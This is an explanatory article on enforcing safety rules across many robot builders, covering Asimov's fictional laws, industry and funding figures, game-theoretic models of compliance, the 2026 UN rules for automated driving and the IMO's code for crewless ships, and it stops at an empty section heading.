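# Governing robots built by many competing governments and agencies

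## Who builds robots, and what it takes to enforce a rule on all of them

Robot governance covers the laws, technical standards and agreements that governments and companies use to try to keep autonomous machines from harming people. These machines have many builders, meaning the states, agencies, armed forces and companies that develop robots or order their development, so no single office can write a rule into all of them. The best-known rules for robots come from fiction, where this problem hardly arises. The American writer Isaac Asimov set out these Three Laws of Robotics in *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of stories mostly from the 1940s. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts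 with the other two.

In Asimov's stories, the laws hold because one company, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, makes nearly every robot, and its engineers put the laws into each robot's brain at the factory. A buyer who wants a robot without them has almost no other manufacturer to buy from.

Yet Asimov also wrote about a customer that obtained an exception. "Little Lost Robot" (1947) takes place at Hyper Base, a government research station whose physicists sometimes work in weak gamma radiation. Short exposure doesn't harm them, but it can destroy a robot's brain. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to drag the men out, so the government ordered a few robots whose First Law omitted the clause about inaction and read only, "No robot may harm a human being." A company mathematician later explains that the firm agreed because the government offered it a fortune and threatened anti-robot legislation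 if it refused.

The order was secret. The firm left serial numbers off the whole model line so that nobody could pick out the altered machines, and it did not tell its own chief robopsychologist, Susan Calvin. Calvin learns of the change only when one altered robot hides among sixty-two ordinary ones that look exactly like it. She immediately sees that the shortened law would let a robot drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it.

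A rule should be easiest to impose when there is only one supplier. Here, the sole supplier gave way to a customer that also made the laws. Real robots have many suppliers and a good number of customers that make laws, so a rule should be harder to enforce on all of them.

### Who builds robots today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. The federation, the industry's trade association, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, which leaves out driverless cars, ships and armed drones. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 percent. The United States followed with almost 38,500, then Japan with 36,219, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer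 than 25,000.

Those figures show where robots are installed, not who makes them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots that Chinese factories installed, or 55 percent. Those 195,000 robots were nearly a third of all industrial robots installed worldwide, and the count excludes exports. Japan has long been the other major producer, and the International Federation of Robotics (2025) still ranked it first among robot-manufacturing countries.

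Robot makers are more scattered outside the factory. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, mostly for moving goods, cleaning and hospitality, along with 34.2 million consumer robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so they leave out part of the market. A year earlier, the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* counted 944 known service robot producers. Four in five had no more than 500 employees, and many were still raising money or building prototypes, so a rule for service robots would have to reach companies that have not yet sold anything.

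Governments pay for much of the research, and they want different things from it. The table lists the programmes and sums from the federation's 2025 overview.

| Funder | Programme | Money (US dollars) | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Key Special Program on Intelligent Robots, updated 2024 | 45.2 million | Independent key sectors of the economy |
| Japan | Moonshot programme, 2020–2050 | 440 million | Robots that learn by themselves and work alongside people, partly for an ageing society |
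| South Korea | Fourth Basic Plan on Intelligent Robots, 2024–2028 | 128 million | Robotics as a core industry |
| European Union | Robotics-related work programme, 2023–2025 | 183.5 million | Industrial leadership, clean energy, health |
| US National Science Foundation | Request for 2024 | About 70 million | Robots for workplaces, hospitals and homes |
| NASA | Artemis, 2021–2025 | 53 billion | Astronauts on the Moon, preparation for Mars |
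| US Department of Defense | 2023 budget for autonomy and robotics | 10.3 billion | Military robots and autonomous vehicles |

The rows are hard to compare because they cover different years and the Artemis figure is for a whole Moon programme, of which robots are a part. Even so, the Defense Department's budget for a single year is roughly 150 times what the National Science Foundation requested. The overview gives a military figure only for the United States, so it offers little evidence of what other armed forces spend.

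China has since begun a new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Its robotics strategy stresses technological self-reliance and the modernisation of older industries, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a report on the federation's figures by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. National aims like these determine whom a common rule would burden most. A requirement of human control over the use of force would directly affect the Defense Department's programme but would hardly affect a Japanese care robot. A rule that slowed the installation of factory robots would hurt China more than any other country.

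### Two sets of principles

Public bodies have tried to write real counterparts to Asimov's laws. In September 2010, the British research councils for engineering and physical sciences and for arts and humanities held a workshop that produced five principles for people who design, build and use robots. The principles place duties on people because a robot is a tool and cannot be held responsible. One principle is that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. Another is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security".

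That exception frees the buyers most likely to want such a robot from the rule. The same thing happened at Hyper Base, but this exception is public and was written into the rule from the start.

The councils offered the principles as a contribution to debate. They fund research and do not license products, so they could not penalise a manufacturer who ignored the principles. Roboticists adopted the principles as a useful starting point, and in 2016 Tony Prescott organised a workshop to revise them, partly to separate the ethical principles from the legal ones.

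South Korea made an earlier attempt in March 2007, when its Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described it as possibly the first government-backed code of its kind. Reuters reported that a task force of 12, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, was drafting standards to protect humans from harm and robots from abuse. The ministry planned to finish within the year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the plan also covered the ethics of users and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

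The same ministry was responsible for promoting the industry. In Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, the director of its robot division said that the charter "reflects our determination to secure the upper hand" in service robots. An office that wants its manufacturers to succeed has a weak motive to stop them from selling. Its ambition is not sinister, and customers may well prefer robots from a country with a code of ethics. That ambition outlived the 2007 deadline. Lexing (2014), a network of law firms, described a national goal of world leadership in robotics by 2018 and an official forecast that every Korean household would own a robot at some point between 2015 and 2020.

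### The parts of enforcement

Enforcing a rule on robots means detecting breaches and either penalizing them or keeping the offending robot out of sale or use. This requires a rule precise enough for breaches to be identified, a way to detect them, a point at which robots can be controlled, a penalty, and a body able to decide cases. A charter of ethics doesn't give anyone the power to take a robot off the market.

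A rule must first be precise, because otherwise nobody can establish that it has been broken. The British principle refers to robots designed "solely or primarily" to kill. The maker of a surveillance drone that also carries a missile can say that killing is not the drone's primary purpose, and no test will settle the matter. A requirement that a stop button cut the power within one second leaves much less to argue about. Several precise rules can still be unclear when they apply together. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of policy on AI-driven robots in the United States, the European Union and Britain, found that the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation overlap in ways that make the requirements confusing.

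Inspectors can easily find a missing brake, but software faults are hard to detect, as Calvin discovered with her sixty-three identical robots. The software can also change after the inspector has left. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary. Robots that keep learning in use can also change after inspection, though this is a milder problem, and Perlo and colleagues argue that existing safety tests do not suit them.

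A point of control is a place or procedure that every robot of a kind must pass through and where someone can refuse it, such as vehicle approval, a port or a launch review. In Asimov's world it was one firm's factory gate. With hundreds of producers, the usual substitute is to control access to the market. An authority can check and certify each design before sale (type approval), or let the maker declare that the product complies and step in only afterwards (self-certification). Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's approvals without testing again, so one check can open many markets. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI-driven robots, which would create a point of control where none exists now. Their proposals mainly concern civilian robots. A robot that an army builds for its own use is not sold, so it passes a point of control only if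 the army's own government has set one up.

The penalty for breaking a rule may be a fine, a recall, the loss of a market or, between states, sanctions. It has to outweigh what the builder gains from the breach. At Hyper Base, the firm had an incentive to break the rule because it stood to suffer for keeping it.

Finally, someone must be able to rule against the accused over its objection. Courts and regulators do this to companies every day. States often reserve this power to themselves. Under a consensus rule, such as the one governing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any participant can block a decision, including one aimed at its own conduct.

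### Two states and one rule

A small game shows how these parts work together. Suppose that states A and B have both accepted a rule that a human must approve every attack by an armed robot. Each chooses privately whether to follow it. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
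| A breaks the rule | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the rule either way, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing sincerely does not help, since each state may want the rule and still do better by breaking it.

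How well the table fits real robots is open to dispute. Vermeer and colleagues lend it some support. They see few if any comprehensive ways to restrict combinations of robot capabilities without endangering economic competitiveness, and they fear that China will dominate the industry. For the United States, that outcome corresponds to the 0 in the table. However, they are writing about civilian robots that an enemy might hijack, and armies may reckon differently. A commander who expects an autonomous weapon to hit his own troops gains less than 5 from fielding it. If the gain fell below 3, a state that expected its rival to keep the rule would keep it too, even without an inspector.

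Now add enforcement. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects a breach and *F* the penalty that follows, so that a state which breaks the rule expects to lose *p* × *F*. Against a partner who keeps the rule, breaking it now brings 5 − *pF*, and restraint is the better choice when

5 − *pF* < 3, that is, when *pF* > 2.

To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from it. That gain is 2 if the other state keeps the rule and 1 if the other state breaks it. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the rule the best choice whatever the other state does, while a penalty below 1 changes neither state's best choice. Between 1 and 2, each state does best by breaking the rule if the other keeps it and by keeping it if the other breaks it, so one state can go on cheating while the other complies.

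The expected loss from cheating is the chance of detection times the penalty, so raising one can make up for lowering the other, but only within limits. With a penalty of 4, detection has to succeed more than half the time. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the penalty must exceed 20, four times the largest prize in the table, and it is hard to see who would impose that on a major power. If they catch none, no penalty is large enough. The expected loss also depends on how often the deciding body condemns the breaches that come before it. If detection works 60 percent of the time and the penalty is 4, the expected loss is 2.4, which is enough to deter cheating. If the body condemns only half of those breaches, the expected loss drops to 1.2 and cheating is worthwhile again, and if the accused holds a veto, it drops to zero.

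States that face the choice every year can enforce the rule without a judge. B can keep the rule until it catches A in a breach and then abandon it for good. A gains 2 once from the breach, but if B catches it, which happens with probability *p*, A's payoff falls from 3 to 1 in every later year. If A values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, it does at least as well by keeping the rule when *p* × *d* / (1 − *d*) is at least 1. For a patient state, with *d* at 0.9, a detection rate of about 11 percent is enough. This method is crude because the punishment destroys the rule for both sides, and a false accusation would do the same. It is even weaker in a race among many teams, since B cannot drop the rule against A without dropping it against everyone.

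Some shared rules need neither inspectors nor fines. Suppose the two states are choosing a radio signal that will stop any robot in an emergency. A's firms already use one signal and B's use another. If both states adopt A's signal, A gets 4 and B gets 3, and if both adopt B's, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different signals, each gets 1, because robots that cross the border will not stop. This is a coordination problem. The states may argue for years over whose signal to use, but once they settle on one, neither has a reason to cheat, because a state that switches alone gets only 1.

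A large home market can change this result. If A's market is so large that A gets 3.5 from using its own signal alone, A will never adopt B's signal, which would bring it only 3. B still gets only 1 if it stands apart, so it has to follow A. If B's market is just as large, B also refuses to switch, and the two standards stay separate because neither state would gain by adopting the other's.

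## Driverless cars: one United Nations rulebook, two ways of enforcing it

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving at a meeting in Geneva. The forum writes technical rules for vehicles, including their brakes and lights. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom all supported the new rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Several of these markets are large enough to keep their own standards, but their governments agreed on one text. They put it under two treaties, only one of which obliges governments to accept each other's approvals.

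The rules apply to automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking, accelerating and signalling while they are switched on. They don't cover driver assistance, where a person remains the driver. That is a large exclusion. Zhang (2026) reports in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* that about 70 percent of new passenger cars sold in China in early 2026 had combined driver assistance. Driverless fleets are still small. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States, after their number more than doubled in 2025.

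### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer first defines the conditions in which its system may drive. This "operational design domain" might restrict a robotaxi to the streets of one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. The company must then show that the car is safe within those limits. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, explains how.

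The company must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and handling risks at every stage, from the first design work to cars already on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically.

Testing takes place in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. A simulator that misjudges wet asphalt can pass a car that would skid on it, so the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. The draft's requirements for this were detailed and even covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, called this part of the draft extremely prescriptive.

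The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at night and offers 500 track runs as evidence. The manufacturer also has to explain why those runs represent the streets where the car will operate. An assessor could accept every test result and still reject the case because none of the test pedestrians wore dark clothes.

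After selling its cars, the manufacturer must monitor them in service and report serious events to the authorities. Each car must carry a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal for the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, sent comments on the draft to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It praised the draft for requiring more than a single round of paperwork, since updates keep changing the software. It also asked for reports to include the miles driven, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worried that the draft would require too much reporting. One of the events that would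 trigger a report was an injury needing "medical attention", which, the Alliance wrote, could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy.

### The competent and careful human driver

An automated system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority that wants to fail a car needs a more exact definition of such a driver than the rough idea everyone has.

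One method is to compare the car with a human driver, scenario by scenario. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a standard under which the system must safely manage any scenario that a competent person could. It is difficult to decide which collisions a competent person could prevent, and the paper calls this an important research topic.

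A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. A car's stopping distance is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the driver's reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. Take a speed of 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. A model driver who reacts in 1 second stops in 28 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 35. Now let a pedestrian step out 30 metres ahead of an automated car that needs 32 metres to stop. The car hits the pedestrian. It fails the test if the model driver is the faster one, who would have stopped in time, and passes if the model driver is the slower one, who would have hit the pedestrian too. These reaction times are invented, but anyone who builds a reference driver has to choose one.

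GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance on this that the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026. Manufacturers would explain how they determined the human level and applied it, taking account of "national specificities". The company being assessed would make the first choice between using a reference driver, as in the calculation above, and an approach based on behaviour, which presumably means checking whether the car drives as a careful person would.

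Both the car industry and its critics dislike the vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that nobody can currently quantify the comparison, and quoted NHTSA's admission that the necessary data, methods and metrics "do not yet exist". Consumer Reports also asked for objective criteria. The Alliance would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure but has a legal advantage in the United States because the phrase already appears in the Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Consumer Reports pointed out that American regulators mostly decide what counts as unreasonable when they investigate defects and breaches, after the cars are on the road.

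### Two votes on the same rules

WP.29 voted twice on 24 June because it administers two agreements with different members. The older agreement, from 1958, has 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. CTV News reported that more than half of the parties voted, all in favour. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement recognise each other's type approvals.

The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement. They belong to a 1998 agreement that produces common texts called global technical regulations but does not require its members to recognise foreign approvals. According to the United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*, it could take effect only once the European Community, Japan and the United States, the largest markets of the time, had all joined. It took effect on 25 August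 2000. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both agreements.

The voting rules also differ. A qualified majority can adopt a rule under the 1958 agreement, while the 1998 agreement needs a consensus of the parties present and voting (European Commission, 2025). Any one of the United States, China or Russia could therefore have blocked the 1998 version, but all three voted for it. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, counting the EU as one, and three that abstained: Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. CTV News reported 13 votes in favour, but the session report is the better source because it lists the voters by name.

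Consensus was probably easier to reach because a yes vote committed a government to little. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should then begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. A government that cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. According to Sidley, parties may also keep their own stricter rules.

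### When the rules take effect

Reports conflict on when the regulation will take effect. UN News wrote that it would enter into force in about a month. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected it to do so in January 2027.

The treaty notice supports Guichard. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) formally sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the parties to the 1958 agreement. They have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do (at least 13 of the 62), the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. A single government can also stay out by giving notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply the regulation from that date. Mutual recognition may therefore cover fewer than 62 parties at first.

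The version under the 1998 agreement has no such waiting period. WP.29 entered it in the agreement's global registry on the day of the vote, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until a government writes it into national law, and governments have no common deadline.

### One car in three markets

Suppose a company has built a robotaxi with no steering wheel and wants to sell the same model in Europe, the United States and China.

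In the EU, the company needs approval before it can sell the car. The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since August 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426, which *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites. If the UN regulation takes effect as planned, the company could apply under it to an authority in Germany, for example. The authority would audit the safety management system, examine the simulation tools and review the safety case, and it could order its own tests. If it approved the car, Japan and the United Kingdom would accept that decision, as long as they apply the UN regulation.

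Much then depends on the German authority. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the rule on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those granting approvals. One party, Australia, issues no type approvals. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess a safety case as deeply as the draft intended. The Alliance has a reason to argue this, since it opposes review before sale in the United States, but if it is right, one hurried review in Germany could put the car on the roads of dozens of countries.

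In the United States, the German approval would have no legal effect. The company would self-certify the car against the federal safety standards, which NHTSA enforces. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that these standards still do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, and that the states are the main authorities over how such cars operate on public roads.

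A driverless car's missing steering wheel could cause more trouble than its software. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reports on a study of how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs and where manufacturers might struggle to show that such vehicles comply. A company can ask for an exemption. Crenshaw's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* cites a request from the robotaxi company Zoox, on which NHTSA invited comments in March 2026.

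Before the June vote, Sidley judged that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. The Alliance suggested that NHTSA instead require safety cases under a separate documentation regulation and audit them without delaying sales. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case would become an "unreviewed self-attestation".

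China plans a mandatory national standard. Its industry ministry had finished the draft and sent it for approval by 25 June 2026, according to the National Business Daily report *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026). The standard covers the whole core of the UN text and adds a uniform set of test scenarios. It also sets more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person, and Level 4 systems, which need no person to take over within their operating domain. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) also mentions stronger duties to train and inform users.

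The company could therefore reuse much of its European safety case in China, but it would have to run the Chinese scenarios too, even with German approval. China already controls access to its market for such cars. In December 2025 it gave conditional permission to its first two Level 3 models.

Under type approval, a company cannot sell a car that fails the review, so it earns nothing from it. Under self-certification, the company can start selling at once, and only the expected cost of a later recall or penalty deters it from skimping on safety. Recorders and incident reports raise that cost by making faults easier to find. They would therefore deter companies more in the United States than in Europe, but the United States has no firm plan to adopt the UN rules on them.

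### Did manufacturers want rules that let them sell everywhere?

A common explanation for the agreement is that manufacturers pressed for it. CTV News describes their fear that other countries would block a car developed for one market, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that fragmented rules raise costs and delay deployment. Li Keqiang, chief scientist at a Chinese national centre for connected vehicles, told Zhang's outlet that a unified framework could end duplicate research and testing. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, made a similar point about extra work for developers.

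Industry also helped run the drafting. The group's four secretaries came from the American Automotive Policy Council, the international manufacturers' organisation OICA, the Japanese body JASIC and the engineering society SAE International. After the vote, the American delegate thanked the council for its leadership in developing the regulations.

The Alliance's letter to NHTSA complicates this account. The Alliance supported adopting the UN text and hoped for "some level of international reciprocity" between the two agreements. It suggested that an American assessment programme might one day serve as a basis for foreign recognition. But it objected to the human-driver benchmark and to any review before sale in the United States, and said it would oppose any implementation that conflicted with American standards. American manufacturers wanted easier access to foreign markets while keeping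 self-certification in the United States.

So far they have gained only part of that. An American company that sells in Europe still needs European type approval, although it can prepare using a text its own government helped write. The 8,000 robotaxis counted in 2025 were all in China and the United States, which are both outside the agreement that provides mutual recognition. If market access had been the only aim, the obvious step would have been to negotiate recognition between those two countries.

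Governments also had their own motives. Sidley reports that the US Department of Transportation has described its work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". Chinese coverage presented the vote as a gain for China's influence over international standards. China's extra scenarios will also reduce the savings for manufacturers that Li described. Demand from manufacturers helps explain why a common text exists, but it explains much less about how each government will apply it.

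Agreeing on the text was largely a coordination problem, but companies still have a reason to disobey it, because skipping a month of testing saves a company money whatever its competitors do.

### Rules that set goals

The new rules mostly state what a car must achieve and let the manufacturer choose how to prove it. In March 2026 Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Critics object that this lets authorities apply the same text differently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation noted that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but have no guidance on how many scenarios are enough.

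In May 2026 a participant from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question until July.

Differences of this kind mainly cost manufacturers money under the 1998 agreement, but under the 1958 agreement they can also affect safety, because a lenient approval in one country can put a vehicle on the roads of other countries. An authority that wants to attract applications has some reason to be lenient, since many of the people exposed to the risk live elsewhere.

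Defenders of the approach can reply that with fixed tests, a manufacturer could tune its car to the published scenarios and neglect everything else. The approach resembles driver licensing, where nobody expects the examiner to test every junction. Goals also suit governments with different legal systems. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators backed the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA (2026)).

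A proposed guidance document would help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements in the same way and explain what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) traces its progress. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. In September the working party sent a revised draft to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027.

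That is more than a month after the 1958 version should take effect. Guichard told AFP that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks", so authorities may have to decide on the first applications before they have agreed on guidance for judging them.

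## Crewless ships: a voluntary code and inspection in port

A shipowner can largely choose which government approves its ship, whereas a carmaker has to meet the rules of each market where it sells. A merchant ship follows the safety law of the country that registers it, called its flag state, and many countries register foreign owners' ships for a fee. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first global code for cargo ships that can sail without a crew. The code is voluntary and may become binding in 2032. While it remains voluntary, the safety of a crewless ship depends mainly on its flag state and on inspectors in the ports where it calls.

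### Goals instead of fixed designs

The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) supplements the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments wrote SOLAS assuming that every ship would have people on board. The new code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers cargo ships on which software or a remote operator does work that a crew would otherwise do, though some of these ships will still carry a crew. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO has put off the question of passenger ships until it has more experience.

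The last of the code's three parts is goal-based. Each chapter sets a goal, then lists the functions a ship needs to meet it and, in most cases, the performance expected. The goal of the navigation chapter is "to provide for safe navigation". One of the functions is that a person can override the automatic navigation system. The override should be simple to use, work independently of the system it controls and let the person take over immediately. The designer decides whether it is a button, a lever or a command on a screen.

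Morgan argues that fixed technical rules written today might be obsolete before they became binding. If the rules set goals instead, somebody has to decide when a goal has been met, as with the rules for driverless cars. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a marine engineers' institute, lists open questions in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, including what weather marks the limit of safe operation, how the vessel detects that it is close to that limit, and what evidence shows that its response is safe. Talbot expects these questions to be much harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed vessels than for a coastal survey boat. He also warns that every regulator and supplier may answer them differently.

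To get approval, the applicant describes how and where the ship will operate, assesses the risks and tests the ship. Simulation can supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. The ship should be as safe as a conventional one within stated limits, such as a maximum wave height or traffic density. If it goes outside those limits, it should enter a planned "fallback state" that avoids harm to people and other ships. In shallow water, that might mean stopping and dropping anchor.

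### A master who may be ashore

Every ship under the code should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and able to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time. The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but should not use it until the master approves it.

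A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it runs. Its operators should at least meet the international qualification standards for seafarers. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and the connection should survive any single failure. If the connection becomes too weak, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.

The code also covers hacking. If hackers break into a centre, a separate mechanism should cut off its communications with the ship. The ship then waits in a fallback state until a secure centre, or someone on board, takes control. The hacked centre may reconnect only after a check shows it is secure.

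### Voluntary now, binding in 2032 at the earliest

The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. Before making the rules binding, IMO wants a trial phase in which governments and industry report how the code works in practice. This phase still has no agreed framework. According to IMO's report on the May session, the working group ran out of time to design one, and the committee postponed the work to its next meeting. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates of that meeting as 14 to 18 December 2026.

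Work on a binding code is due to begin in 2028. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting it and 1 January 2032 as the date it enters into force. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target, which it may revisit.

The binding code would take effect through a new chapter of SOLAS. Under the procedure for other SOLAS amendments from the May session, an amendment counts as accepted unless there are objections from more than a third of the treaty's governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The tonnage condition gives the countries with the largest registries more influence than they would have if only the number of governments counted.

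### From flag state to port state

Enforcement starts with the flag state, which surveys the ship and issues its safety certificates, or authorises a classification society (a private organisation that inspects ships) to do so. When the ship calls at a foreign port, officers of that country (the port state) may board it and check that its condition matches its papers. They can order the owner to repair a fault and, if the fault is serious, detain the ship. A ship with a bad enough record can lose access to a whole region's ports.

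This second check matters because flag states compete for ships. A registry earns fees from each ship, and an owner who dislikes one registry's demands can move to another. In the twentieth century, Panama and Liberia built up large fleets by offering foreign owners low taxes and few restrictions on whom they hired. A registry that tolerated worn-out ships gained customers, while a wreck usually damaged another country's coast. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its cargo of oil onto French beaches.

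Fourteen European maritime authorities responded in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, under which they coordinate inspections and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although Russia's membership is suspended. A similar agreement for Asia and the Pacific, the Tokyo MOU, took effect in 1994.

The Paris MoU also publishes a ranking of flag states, based on three years of inspections, for every flag with at least 30. It takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its yardstick and allows a margin for luck. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limits are

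0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and one between the limits goes on the Grey List. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7 percent would be 401 detentions, and the limits are 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is on the White List. The table shows some of the results for 2023 to 2025 from Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), with rates calculated from its counts.

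| Flag | List | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Vanuatu | Black | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The average rate for all flags over these years was about 4 percent, so Panama did worse than average and still made the White List. Even so, the ranking identifies the worst registries. The ten Black List flags accounted for about 5 percent of inspections but a fifth of detentions. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* notes that a flag's bad ranking also counts against its ships in their risk profiles. Inspectors use those profiles to choose which ships to board.

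It is less clear whether shipping as a whole is getting safer. The Paris MoU detained ships in 2.99 percent of inspections in 2019 and 4.18 percent in 2025, when it made 688 detentions and banned 19 ships. It found no single type of fault behind the increase and warned that standards may be slipping. Inspectors don't choose ships at random, so the rate may also have risen because they got better at picking bad ones.

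Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows a record 35,546 inspections and a falling detention rate, though the rate is still above its pre-pandemic level. An announcement of those results, *Tokyo MOU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, credits the inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships, citing a fall in accident rates alongside detentions. This is weak evidence, since better equipment or newer ships could have lowered both.

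Some owners avoid the system. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations. Other ships pass along European coasts without calling at a port, so they do not undergo the regular inspections.

### A lenient flag and a strict port

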